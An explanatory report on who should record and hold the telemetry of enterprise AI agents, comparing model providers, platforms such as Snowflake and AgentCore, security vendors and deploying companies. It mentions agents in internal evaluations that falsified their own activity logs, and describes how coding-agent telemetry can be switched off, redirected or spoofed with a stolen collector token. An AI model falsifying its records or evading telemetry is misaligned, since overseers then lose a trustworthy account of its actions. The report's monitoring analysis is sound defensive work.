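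Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, sells a gateway called Cortex AI Gateway, which was in public preview in November 2026, according to its announcement that month. A customer points its agents at the gateway's address, and the gateway records each model or tool call as a span, with the user's verified identity, the token counts and the outcome, such as a policy denying a tool call. The spans go into a table in the customer's Snowflake account, and only users with a specific privilege can read them. The gateway records prompts and responses only if the customer turns on a separate setting. If the customer later turns that setting off, the text already in the table stays readable.

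Because the gateway counts tokens itself, the customer can check the provider's bill against that count. Snowflake reports that at first it could not tie nearly half of its AI spending to any engineer. Its staff compared telemetry with billing data by hand, found an error in a provider's bill and got a refund. Snowflake tells this story to sell its gateway, but it is right that a customer with only the provider's count has no way to dispute it.

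A gateway doesn't record what happens between calls. Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* gives the example of a command that takes 60% of a coding agent's working time. The command runs on the developer's computer, so only telemetry from the agent's own software can reveal it. Snowflake's gateway can collect that telemetry and combine it with its own spans, but this setting is off by default. Until someone turns it on, a gateway operator doesn't have plans, hand-offs and retries in one place.

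| Product | Recorded by default | Where it goes | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Nothing | Wherever the developer sends it; Azure Monitor with the Foundry shortcut | People with access to that destination |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Agent steps, tool names, times, errors and token counts; text depends on the framework | CloudWatch, in the customer's account | People to whom the customer gives access |
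| Snowflake Cortex AI Gateway | Each model and tool call, with user, outcome and token counts, but no text | A table in the customer's Snowflake account | Users whose role has the privilege to monitor the gateway |

In all three products, the customer's administrators decide which of its people can read the traces. Amazon and Snowflake sell storage and search, and neither claims to own the contents. But both operate the machines on which the agent or its calls run, so the customer depends on the vendors' contracts and internal controls to keep vendor staff from reading the traces.

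Customer control also has a weakness, because a customer's administrators may be able to delete records. Snowflake also hosts agents, and according to its *Monitor Cortex Agent requests*, nobody can modify the entries in the agents' event table. But Snowflake lets administrators with a particular role delete entries. An administrator with that role at the manufacturer could not change the record of an order from 48,000 euros to 4,800 euros, but could delete the record.

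Platforms also differ in how much control over logging they give individual teams. On the platform of Databricks, another data company, an administrator creates one table for the whole organisation, and the gateway records every request and response in it. Databricks' *Monitor all AI activity using the unified trace table* presents this as a way to close the gaps left when teams don't turn logging on. A manufacturer that uses Microsoft's library would have to enforce logging itself for each agent.

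A platform's broad view covers only the agents that run on it. If the manufacturer ran its purchasing agent on AgentCore, its customer service agent in Foundry and its programmers' agents through Snowflake, each vendor would have a good record of one agent and nothing on the other two. Groves warns that one layer that does not follow the common conventions can break the whole trace, which is a risk when such agents work on the same task.

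### How vendors profit from traces

A vendor that gives away its framework needs another source of income, and tracing is an obvious one. LangChain gives away its agent framework and sells LangSmith, a service for tracing and evaluating agents. Microsoft gives away Agent Framework and charges for the data that customers send to Azure Monitor. Snowflake earns money when customers store and search traces. These vendors have a reason to make tracing good, because customers won't pay for bad traces, but they also have a reason to make it difficult for customers to leave.

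The names of the fields in a trace can tie a customer to one vendor. If a framework records token use under a name that only its maker's tracing service recognises, a customer that moves to another service has to rewrite its instrumentation or translate every span. Groves also points out that if the customer's spending dashboard adds up a field with one name and a new framework uses another, the dashboard will show zero without any error message.

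Groves ranked the software that emits agent telemetry by how closely it follows OpenTelemetry's conventions. Langfuse and OpenInference, a format from the observability company Arize, came last. Both offer adapters that replace the standard names in spans with their own. Vercel's AI SDK, a popular library for building AI applications, ranked slightly higher because it emits some standard fields, although its own names come first. Microsoft's framework and Amazon's Strands were in the top group. Groves calls the ranking personal and works for a company that would gain if customers could easily bring their traces to it, but the field names are public, so anyone can check them.

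Some of the private formats may have a more innocent explanation. Several of these projects had to invent their own names in 2023 and early 2024 because no standard existed. OpenTelemetry formed its working group on generative AI in early 2024, and the group's first releases that year didn't cover tools or agents. Whether a company kept its own names after the standard covered them is better evidence of its motives.

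Charging by volume affects what telemetry customers keep. Agent traces have more and larger spans than those of ordinary software, and Snowflake describes teams that sample or discard telemetry to control the cost, then lack it when something goes wrong. Snowflake sells cheaper storage, so it has an interest in emphasizing the problem. Still, a manufacturer could easily discard records it later needs, because it can't tell at the time which runs will matter.

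The vendor of a hosted platform has the same conflict of interest as a model provider. If a bug in its orchestration software let one approval cover two orders, the vendor would hold the evidence of its own error.

### Microsoft's audit logs and Storm-0558

Microsoft has already faced a dispute over who gets the fuller logs of a hosted service. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. Its victims included officials at the US State and Commerce Departments.

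The State Department discovered the intrusion in June, when an alert set up by its security team went off. The alert was based on a log event called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to messages in a mailbox. At the time, Microsoft included that event only in its premium audit service, which the State Department had paid for. Victims with cheaper licences did not have these events in their logs.

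US officials and security researchers criticised Microsoft for charging extra for logs that customers needed to detect a break-in at Microsoft. On 19 July 2023, about a week after the break-in became public, Microsoft announced that standard customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also raised the default retention period for those customers from 90 to 180 days. In February 2024, Microsoft made the wider logs available to all US federal agencies that used the audit service.

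The episode supports platform vendors in one respect, because only the platform could record the intrusion. The attackers went straight to Microsoft's servers with forged tokens, so nothing on the State Department's own computers would have recorded them. But Microsoft missed the intrusion until the department reported it, which the department could do only because it had the log and knew what normal access looked like. If a vendor keeps such logs to itself or prices most customers out of them, those customers can't use them to catch intrusions the vendor misses.

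Microsoft was also missing records of its own systems. It never established how the group got the key, and said its retention policies had left it without logs of the theft. Agent platforms now make similar decisions about price and retention, and the manufacturer would do well to ask which records of a refused or repeated order come with the basic service.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions standardise

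OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI specify what to call a span, which details it should carry and what those details mean. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an overview from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, lists operations for creating and invoking an agent, planning, running a workflow and executing a tool. The conventions also cover metrics, the scores that evaluation tools produce, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools.

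Shared definitions matter as much as shared names. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives the example of input tokens. Suppose the purchasing agent sends 10,000 tokens, of which the provider has 9,000 cached from an earlier call. OpenAI reports 10,000 input tokens, while Anthropic reports 1,000 and lists the cached 9,000 in a separate field. A chart that copies both numbers makes Anthropic's call look a tenth the size. The conventions include cached tokens in the total, so instrumentation that follows them reports 10,000 for both.

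Holloran also describes the optional setting for recording content, which can put prompts and responses in spans, in separate event records, or in both. The conventions define how to record the text but leave retention, access and redaction to whoever operates the system. A product that uses the format may also make a different choice about recording content. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, the guide to exporting traces from its AI gateway, lists prompts and completions among the contents of the exported spans.

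Published accounts disagree on whether the conventions are finished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Shah, 2026) reports that the project released a stable version in June 2026. The observability vendor OpenObserve describes the core fields for model calls as stable or close to it.

The project's own documents contradict both. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed the status as "Development" in April 2026, and its agent conventions gave the same label to every field specific to generative AI, including the name of the requested model. The project created a separate repository for this work in May, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers there. Wang dates the move to June and found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in it was still marked "Development".

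The move in June may explain the mistaken reports of a stable release. Shah's sample code is some evidence for this, because it identifies the provider with the field gen_ai.system. According to Greptime, version 1.37 of the conventions had already replaced that field with gen_ai.provider.name.

Unfinished conventions can be useful, but their users have to keep track of versions. OpenTelemetry asks the makers of older instrumentation to keep the old names unless developers opt in to the new ones, so that an update doesn't break customers' dashboards. As a result, both sets of names are in use. Sample traces in Microsoft's and Amazon's guides still contain the old gen_ai.system, while Cloudflare's gateway uses gen_ai.model.provider, which matches neither version. A search for all calls to one provider would have to include three names.

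### How a common format weakens lock-in

A customer whose agents emit a common format can redirect the traces without changing the agents. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) highlights a community post that describes switching vendors later as a configuration change in the Collector, OpenTelemetry's program for receiving and forwarding telemetry. The customer can also use two vendors at once. Sentry, which sells error monitoring, shows users of Vercel's AI SDK how to add Sentry as a destination while keeping Vercel's existing export, and estimates that this takes 15 to 20 minutes.

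Customers can also switch away from private formats more easily than before. In May 2026, the Collector gained a component that translates spans from OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, another independent format, into the official names without requiring customers to change their instrumentation. The same month, Arize offered to donate OpenInference's instrumentation code to OpenTelemetry. OpenInference's packages for frameworks such as LangChain had millions of downloads a month. Under the proposal, OpenTelemetry's vocabulary would remain the standard, so Arize would give up some control over the format and compete more on what its service does with the traces.

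Wang describes the resulting portability as "directional, not automatic", and customers do remain partly tied to their old vendor. The manufacturer can immediately send new traces to another vendor, but two years of old ones stay with the previous vendor unless it exports them, along with the alerts and searches that its staff built. The new system may also be unable to interpret details that the conventions don't cover, such as the purchasing manager's approval.

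Groves advises customers to inspect the raw spans instead of trusting a vendor's compatibility claim, and recommends Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that checks field names against the official list. The manufacturer could do this before signing a contract by sending the spans from one test purchase to two competing services and checking whether both show eight model calls, one sub-agent and one approved order.

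## The case for security and observability vendors

A manufacturer that runs agents on several platforms gets a partial set of records from each, and none covers the rest of its computers. Suppose a thief steals the purchasing manager's password and approves the valve order in her name at 09:24:38. The agent's trace looks normal because the approval came from the right account. But the company's login system recorded a sign-in to that account from another country at 09:20, and her laptop's records showed it had been off all morning. A security vendor that collects all three records can connect them, whereas the model provider and the framework vendor have at most the trace.

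Datadog describes a case in which someone creates an API key for Claude shortly after a suspicious login. An analyst can investigate both events in one place, then bring in network activity and data from laptops and other devices. This ability to combine records is the best argument for a specialist vendor, because a hijacked agent acts with real permissions and its own records may contain nothing odd.

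The vendor also built neither the model nor the tool, so it has no stake in which one failed and can report a fault in either. When 4,000 valves arrive instead of 400, the model provider would rather find the fault in the tool, and the framework vendor would rather find it in the model.

Security vendors can spread the cost of round-the-clock monitoring over many clients. A manufacturer that wants one person watching alerts at all times has to employ at least five people full-time, because a week has 168 hours. The security company eSentire offers round-the-clock monitoring of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. Its staff compare Claude activity with endpoint, login and cloud data, and respond to threats for the customer. A vendor that finds an attack at one client can also look for it at the others.

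### How vendors obtain the data

Vendors have four main ways to collect agent records, and each has a different gap.

| Method | Where the vendor collects | What it misses | Can it block an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance interface | The model provider's servers | Content from agents that customers build on the provider's API | No |
| Endpoint sensor | The computer on which the agent runs | Agents that run in someone else's cloud | Yes, on that computer |
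| Gateway | A relay between the agent and its models or tools | Calls that bypass the relay, and work between calls | Yes |
| OpenTelemetry feed | The agent's own software | Anything the software does not emit | No |

Compliance interfaces are the easiest to connect because the customer supplies a key and installs little or nothing. The vendor's software then retrieves new records from the provider at intervals, as Varonis describes for its own product. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced 28 integrations on 21 May, and the number has since passed 100.

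This method reveals very little about the purchasing agent, though, because Anthropic's interface leaves out the agent's prompts and responses. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, warns of the same gap at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT Enterprise logs exclude applications built on its API. A vendor connected this way could tell the manufacturer that somebody had created an API key, but not that an agent had used it to order valves.

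Endpoint sensors are programs that record activity on a computer, such as the commands an agent runs. They suit coding agents, which do much of their work on programmers' laptops, but they can't record what an agent does in a provider's cloud. *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, a guide from Speakeasy, a company that tracks AI use and spending, says that OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends no telemetry from the user's device for web tasks, so Speakeasy has to get the token counts for those tasks from OpenAI.

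The vendor does not need the model provider's cooperation if it uses a gateway or an OpenTelemetry feed. The manufacturer can route the purchasing agent's calls through the vendor's relay, or have its own orchestration layer send the vendor all fifteen spans. If it sends the spans, the manufacturer decides how much text to include with them.

### What reaches Elastic from Claude Cowork

Elastic sells software for searching logs and detecting attacks. Its *Claude Cowork* documents an OpenTelemetry feed from Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, and lists every field. An employee might ask Cowork to email a supplier's price list to a colleague, and the agent might pick an outside address by mistake.

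| Question about the email | What Elastic receives |
|---|---|
| Who was using the agent? | The user's email address and account identifiers |
| What did the user ask for? | The length of the prompt; the text only if prompt logging is on |
| Which tool ran? | The tool's name and the server that supplied it |
| What permitted the call? | Accept or reject, and whether a setting or the user decided |
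| What went into the tool? | The size of the input in bytes |
| What came out? | Success or failure, the duration and the size of the result |
| What did the model answer? | The number of tokens, but no text |

An analyst could see that this employee's agent sent an email, that a setting allowed it and that the input was unusually large. But the feed leaves out the address and the price list, so the analyst couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong. The feed covers permissions better than the standard OpenTelemetry fields, which don't include one for approvals.

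Elastic receives much more from Codex through OpenAI's compliance logs, which include the text of prompts and responses, the input to each tool and the decision to approve or deny a call. How thoroughly a vendor can investigate an agent therefore depends on the feed it receives. Anthropic offers the content of Cowork's tool calls through its compliance interface, but a customer that wants the address would have to connect that interface as well and match the two sets of records.

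### Detecting an action without being able to block it

Suppose the mistaken email leaves at 14:00. According to Sumo Logic's *Claude Compliance*, a setup guide from another log vendor, events take about a minute to appear in Anthropic's interface. If the vendor collects them every five minutes, roughly as often as Speakeasy checks one of OpenAI's feeds, it may not receive the event until 14:06, when the price list is already in a stranger's inbox.

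More frequent collection would shorten the delay, but the interface would still report only what had already happened. Speakeasy acknowledges that activity it knows only from logs can be "observed and billed, but not blocked in real time". An OpenTelemetry feed arrives sooner but has the same limit. For example, Cowork sends Elastic a record of each permission decision but doesn't wait for a reply before running the tool.

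A vendor can block an agent's action only if it controls a point where the action waits for permission. Palo Alto Networks (2026) describes its gateway as such a point, where software inspects each request and can stop it. The customer then has to decide whether agents stop working or carry on unchecked when the gateway fails.

Late detection still has value when an attack takes time. If a thief plans to use a stolen key all afternoon, an alert after six minutes prevents most of the damage. But buyers should be careful with the word "real-time", which appears in several vendors' descriptions in Anthropic's directory. A vendor that promises to enforce rules in real time needs a gateway or a sensor in addition to the compliance interface.

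Collection can also fail without anyone noticing. Sumo Logic offers two ways to fetch Claude's records and recommends the one that allows for Anthropic's one-minute delay. The other may skip events that arrive late, and it collects no chat messages.

### How independent the vendors are

Observability vendors commonly charge by the volume of data they take in, so they earn more when customers record more, whether or not the extra data is useful. Agents can produce a lot of repeated data because each model call contains the conversation so far. If the manufacturer recorded full text, the planner's request would appear in all six of the main agent's "chat" spans, and the vendor would bill for six copies. The vendor would lose money by advising the manufacturer to store the text once. A flat price per agent would reverse the incentive, because extra data would add to the vendor's storage costs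 but not to its revenue.

Many of these vendors also sell agents. Sumo Logic promotes its Dojo AI agents alongside its Claude integration. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026) describes Arize's AI assistant, Alyx, which scans logs and suggests changes to the customer's code. If a vendor's agent wrongly dismissed an alert about the valve order, the vendor would have the same conflict of interest as a model provider.

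Vendors that use compliance interfaces depend on the model providers as well. Anthropic decides which records to supply for each product, and vendors apply to join its partner programme. Elastic's customers have to ask OpenAI's support staff to give their key permission to read OpenAI's logs. OpenAI moved its Compliance API into a new logs platform in December 2025, according to a later update to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024).

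So far the providers have mostly expanded these interfaces. OpenAI's new platform added types of records, and Anthropic added sessions from Cowork and Claude Code. Vendors' dependence on the providers is still a weakness, because a provider that removed a field would remove it for every vendor at once. A vendor might also hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about a company that supplies its data and lists the vendor in a directory. Gateways and OpenTelemetry feeds from the customer's own software avoid most of this problem.

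### Who has bought the monitoring companies

A customer can choose an independent vendor and find a year later that another company owns it. Four such deals took place or were announced in the first five months of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Buyer | Company bought | What the company makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | ClickHouse, a database company | Langfuse | Tracing and evaluation of AI applications |
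| 9 March (announced) | OpenAI, a model provider | Promptfoo | Security tests for AI applications |
| April | Cisco, a networking and security company | Galileo | Monitoring and evaluation of agents |
| 29 May (completed) | Palo Alto Networks, a security company | Portkey | An AI gateway |

The dates come from the buyers' announcements, except Cisco's date, which Whiting reports. Cisco plans to combine Galileo with the observability products of its subsidiary Splunk.

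OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo matters most for independence. OpenAI (2026) said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used Promptfoo, and that it planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating and running agents. A Frontier customer could then get the model, the platform and the security test from one company. Anyone who uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's would also be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, which lets outsiders check how the tests work, but OpenAI would still choose which tests to develop next.

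The Langfuse deal raises fewer concerns. ClickHouse makes the database Langfuse already ran on and has no leading model of its own to protect. ClickHouse (2026) also committed to keeping Langfuse's core open source, so customers can still run it on their own machines and keep custody of their traces.

Palo Alto Networks now sells a gateway, an identity-verification product for agents, and an observability service called Chronosphere. Having all three should help it connect the stolen password to the false approval. But a single break-in at the vendor could also expose more, and a customer who wants to leave has more to replace. A manufacturer that picks a vendor for its independence would be wise to negotiate the right to leave and take its records if a model provider buys the vendor.

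### Breaches at monitoring vendors

Braintrust sells a service for monitoring and evaluating AI applications. On 4 May 2026 it discovered that hackers had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. The account probably gave them access to the API keys that Braintrust's customers used to call AI models. Braintrust told customers the next day and urged them to replace the keys. It confirmed that the breach had affected at least one customer, and three more reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models.

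The leak came from a monitoring company, and calls made with a stolen key do not appear in the traces that the customer pays a vendor to watch. The three customers noticed a change in usage, which the model provider measures, so the incident supports part of the model providers' case.

A vendor needs a customer's model keys if it runs tests or relays calls, but not if it only receives traces. Jaime Blasco, the technology chief of Nudge Security, therefore made too broad a claim when he told SecurityWeek that every evaluation, observability and gateway tool a company adopts "becomes a credential warehouse".

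Anodot sells software that detects anomalies in business data. In April 2026, attackers used authentication tokens stolen from Anodot to take data from several of its customers, according to *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026), an alert from RH-ISAC, a security group for retailers and hotels. Most of the thefts targeted data that the customers stored with Snowflake, but the attackers did not break into Snowflake's own systems. Paganini's *ShinyHunters exploit Anodot incident to target Vimeo* (2026) reports that the video site Vimeo lost technical data, video titles and some customers' email addresses, but no passwords or payment details. Anodot's business is not agent telemetry, but an agent-monitoring vendor with standing access to its clients' data would present the same risk.

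Model providers can also be victims of a breach at one of their vendors. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a breach at Mixpanel, which measured traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. An attacker exported names, email addresses and approximate locations. Mixpanel learned of the intrusion on 9 November, but OpenAI couldn't tell exactly whose details had leaked until Mixpanel gave it the affected data 16 days later, on 25 November. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel. The attacker got no prompts or API keys, which a web analytics company has no reason to hold.

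Customers can limit the damage in the same way, by giving a vendor less access. Speakeasy tells customers to create a key that can only read OpenAI's compliance logs. Someone who stole it could read employees' conversations but could not run models at the customer's expense. Trend Micro (2026) has customers run its Claude connector in their own Amazon accounts, while the detections appear on Trend Micro's dashboard. This can keep the key to Anthropic's interface out of the vendor's systems.

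### Auditor or bookkeeper

Companies often want a security vendor to check the record as an outsider, as a financial auditor does. But an auditor examines and gives an opinion on books that the client keeps and remains responsible for. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accounting firms from keeping the books of listed companies they audit, since they would otherwise be checking their own work. Auditors do keep copies of the evidence they relied on, and they have a conflict of interest because their clients pay them.

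Most security vendors collect, reformat and store event records. Datadog's *Claude Compliance* describes how its software fetches Anthropic's events, rearranges them into Datadog's own fields and adds a location based on the user's network address. Global Relay, another company in Anthropic's directory, sells an archive to financial firms that must retain their communications.

Vendors also search the log entries for attacks, but even a month without alerts doesn't show that the logs are complete. If a vendor's software skipped some events, the vendor would be badly placed to notice.

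An auditor at the manufacturer might pick 50 orders from the purchasing system and look for the trace and the approval behind each one, which would reveal missing traces. The auditor might then pick 50 traces that report an order and check that the purchasing system has exactly one order for each, which would reveal orders that failed or went through twice. The auditor would need to read the records for a few weeks but not to run the system that stores them.

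A security firm could do this work for a manufacturer whose traces it does not store. If the firm does store them, it can still detect attacks, but the manufacturer should get someone else to check that nothing is missing.

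## The case for deploying enterprises

The purchasing agent can spend the manufacturer's money only because the manufacturer lets it. The manufacturer chose the agent's task, gave it access to the contract database, set its spending limit and required the purchasing manager's approval for larger orders. No vendor took part in those decisions. The case for deployers is that the organisation that gives an agent its authority should keep the record of how the agent used that authority.

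Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that banks, hospitals, factories and ministries should record who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it and what happened. They expect people in these organisations to make most of the decisions that advanced AI influences. A manufacturer, for example, will face questions about such decisions from its supplier, its customers and perhaps a regulator, and it can't answer them without a record.

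The manufacturer also knows what the agent was supposed to do. An order for 4,000 valves may be a mistake, or the company may be opening a second production line. A security vendor could flag the order as unusual, but someone with the production plan has to decide whether it is wrong.

Agent telemetry records contain confidential data that the deployer has promised to protect. Each additional company that holds them adds agreements to amend, as the reaction to Anthropic's 30-day rule showed. Business customers also told Anthropic that many of them restrict who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and already employ people cleared to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that these customers objected to the outside reviewer, not to review itself. It also cautions that they were a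 self-selected group of large buyers.

Finally, only the deployer is involved with every agent it uses. If the manufacturer's programmers use Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, the manufacturer can send telemetry from all three to one collector of its own. In July, Copilot administrators gained the ability to impose a collector on every developer, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026).

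### What the deployer has to run

In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes a collector that Elastic's own security team runs for Claude Code and Cowork. Employees' computers send events to the collector, which checks a token, sorts the events by product and writes them to Elastic's database. Security software on the same computers separately records processes, files and network connections. When Claude Code runs a command, the team can match the two records by machine and time. The agent's telemetry shows what the user asked for and what the agent ran, and the security software shows what the command did.

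Elastic sells this software, but other companies can build the same thing from standard parts. The Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO sends Claude Code's telemetry from all employees' devices through its own collector to a Google database, according to *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*.

For the purchasing agent, the second record is in the purchasing system. If the manufacturer stores the trace identifier with each order, it can compare the 400 valves in the trace with the 4,000 in the order. It can add the identifier because it controls both the tool and the system the tool writes to. Claude Code can help with such matching because, when tracing is on, it passes its trace identifier to the commands it runs, so the company's own programs can add spans to the same trace.

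An agent should not write its own record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the system that watches the agent to write it, and they point to agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations that falsified their own activity logs in 2026. Coding agents need particular care because they often run on the same computer as the telemetry software. GitHub keeps the collector's token away from the programs that Copilot starts, because an agent that obtained the token could send the collector false events.

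The collector soon holds some of the company's most sensitive data. Anthropic tells customers of one of its add-ins that their organisation owns the telemetry it collects, and that they should assume it includes the content of prompts, documents, mailboxes and calendars. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises customers to send Codex telemetry only to collectors they control, and to use access controls, retention limits and redaction. Redaction is easy to get wrong. For example, Claude Code can put a prompt's text in two fields of the same event, so a rule that deletes only one leaves the text in the other.

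Customers also have to review the records themselves, since Claude Code sends raw events and leaves detection to them. OpenAI (2026) describes how it does this for its employees' use of Codex. When security software flags unusual Codex activity, an AI agent reads the Codex log, including the original request, the approvals and the tool results. It passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or a threat.

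### What Claude Code and Codex leave out by default

Neither product exports telemetry to the customer's collector until someone turns the export on. If the manufacturer does that and changes nothing else, it gets the following:

| Item | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the user's prompt | No, only its length | No, only its length |
| Output of a tool | No | A snippet |
| Whether a tool call got permission, and whether a user or a setting gave it | Yes | Yes |
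| Duration and success of a tool call | Yes | Yes |

If a programmer had used Claude Code to write the order tool that treats 400 valves as 400 boxes, the collector would show that she sent a 180-character prompt and accepted an edit, and that the edit succeeded. It would not show whether she had told the agent that the supplier sells valves in boxes, so the manufacturer couldn't tell whether the error began with her or with the model.

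Companies that investigate agents seem to find that these defaults record too little. OpenAI advises customers to leave prompt logging off unless their policy permits it, but the configuration OpenAI published for its own use of Codex turns prompt logging on. Elastic's team turned on logging of both prompts and tool details for Claude Code.

Even the most detailed logging settings leave gaps. Anthropic lets customers log the full requests and responses that Claude Code exchanges with the model, except for the model's reasoning, which it always removes. Claude Code's traces also omit a tool's output when the call ends in an error, which is often when an investigator would want it.

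Customers should inspect real events before relying on any list of fields. Niemi writes that Cowork exports prompts and tool details by default, while Elastic's documentation of the same feed lists prompt text as optional and, for a tool's input, lists only the size.

### Settings that employees cannot switch off

Administrators can deploy managed settings to employees' computers, and these override the employees' own choices. If an administrator uses them to set the telemetry collector's address in Claude Code, the software removes any conflicting address a developer has set. But the developer can still turn off logs or metrics unless the administrator locks those switches too. Before version 2.1.217, developers could also redirect one type of telemetry to another collector, so the company has to keep the software up to date.

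Codex gives employees more freedom. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Its telemetry example is in the defaults, so a programmer could turn telemetry off and work unrecorded, perhaps for an afternoon, until Codex restarts and restores the defaults. Administrators could partly close this gap by requiring a hook, a script that Codex runs at set moments, such as before each shell command. The script could write its own record.

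Someone could also tamper with telemetry through downloaded code, because projects can contain their own settings files for coding agents. Codex ignores telemetry settings in those files, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Claude Code doesn't let a project choose where telemetry goes, but does let it turn off types of telemetry that the administrator hasn't locked.

Claude Code can fetch the company's settings from Anthropic's servers, but if the first fetch on a new computer fails, it normally starts without them. Anthropic offers an option that makes the program refuse to start instead. Settings that the company installs on the device give stronger protection because the operating system can stop users from editing them. But an employee with administrator rights on an unmanaged computer can alter Claude Code itself, according to Anthropic's guide *Configure server-managed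 settings (public beta)*.

Sessions in Anthropic's cloud never read settings installed on a device, so a company whose employees run sessions both on their devices and in the cloud needs both methods. According to Anthropic, neither method applies to the cloud sessions that employees start by tagging Claude in Slack, so an administrator has to configure telemetry for those sessions separately. They also run under an identity shared by the whole organisation, so their telemetry doesn't reliably identify who gave the instruction.

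Strict security settings can stop the telemetry. Codex can't reach the collector if the company runs it without network access, and Cowork's export fails silently if the company hasn't added the collector to the list of permitted addresses. The manufacturer should therefore compare the computers that have an agent installed with those that send events.

A deployer thus depends on its vendors to build the switches it needs. It still has good reason to use those switches, because the providers' own exports have gaps too. Codex runs that use an API key, such as automated jobs on a company's build server, don't appear in OpenAI's compliance exports, according to *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (2026). The company has to record those runs itself.

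### Why a deployer might keep a poor record

A company that is responsible for its agent's actions may prefer not to keep a full record of what went wrong. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing manager approves an agent's order for 4,000 valves without reading the quantity. The manufacturer would like to tell the supplier that the agent exceeded its authority. The supplier has the order and the email, but the record of the approval is in the manufacturer's log.

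The manufacturer might never have recorded the manager's approval, even without intending to hide it, because the default settings leave out so much. It might also delete the record before a dispute begins. Claude Code, for example, deletes session transcripts from a user's computer after 30 days by default, so they would be gone if a dispute began in the sixth week. Or the manufacturer might release the part of the trace that shows the model's error and withhold the part that shows the manager's approval.

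Google's automatic deletion of internal chats is an example of a convenient default. In a lawsuit over Google's app store, a US federal judge found in 2023 that the company had failed to preserve employees' chats. Its system deleted many of them after 24 hours unless someone turned history on, and Google had left employees to judge which chats were relevant to the case.

Retention periods help if the company sets them before anyone knows which runs will matter, and some laws prescribe a minimum. But a retention period can't preserve an approval that nobody recorded.

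The company can also separate the people who keep the log from those who operate the agent, as *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan* recommends. For example, the purchasing department could run the agent while internal audit controls the log and decides on deletions. This separation would stop a purchasing manager from hiding her own mistake, but it would do little if the board wanted the company to hide one.

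Rosenbacke and colleagues see a similar danger at AI laboratories. They want an outside supervisor to time how long a laboratory takes to build and check a model, because the laboratory could skew both times in its own favour. The same reasoning counts against letting a manufacturer hold the only log of its own agent.

A deployer can hide less when others hold copies of its telemetry. In the valve dispute, the model provider received the manager's answer when the orchestration layer passed it back to the model. If the provider keeps prompts for 30 days, the supplier might obtain that text through a court, provided it acts quickly. Under zero data retention, the provider would have nothing to hand over. That arrangement best protects the manufacturer's confidential data, but it removes an outside check on the manufacturer's honesty.

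### Agents that nobody registered

A company can't set up telemetry for an agent it doesn't know it has. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, and 82% said their organisations had discovered unknown agents in the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The alliance sees a contradiction between these discoveries and the 68% of respondents who were confident they could see their agents, but a company that searches for unknown agents and finds some may have good reason to be confident.

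These numbers are rough. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. A company that found two forgotten scripts also counts the same in the 82% figure as one that found a hundred agents with access to its bank account.

Even known agents can be hard to pick out in a company's logs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. If the purchasing agent logs in with the planner's account, for example, its orders look like hers. Responsibility for agents' access is often split as well, according to a survey of 228 professionals covered in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*

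Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. An agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. This would deal well with agents whose owners have left the company, but employees who start agents without permission are unlikely to register them. The manufacturer would have to look for those agents in its model providers' invoices, its list of API keys and its network traffic.

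If a company has agents running that it doesn't know about, that weakens its claim to have the complete picture, but it doesn't strengthen a vendor's claim. A model provider receives every call that a forgotten agent makes to its model, yet can't tell that the company has forgotten the agent.

### When agent logs become employee monitoring

When an employee signs in with a Claude account, each Claude Code event carries their email address. The telemetry can include how long they were active, how many lines of code changed and how much the work cost. Classmethod's *I tried visualizing Claude Code's OTel logs in a CloudWatch dashboard* shows how to turn such data into a team dashboard and a weekly Slack message about who uses which features. OpenAI uses its Codex logs both for security and to track how its staff adopt the tool.

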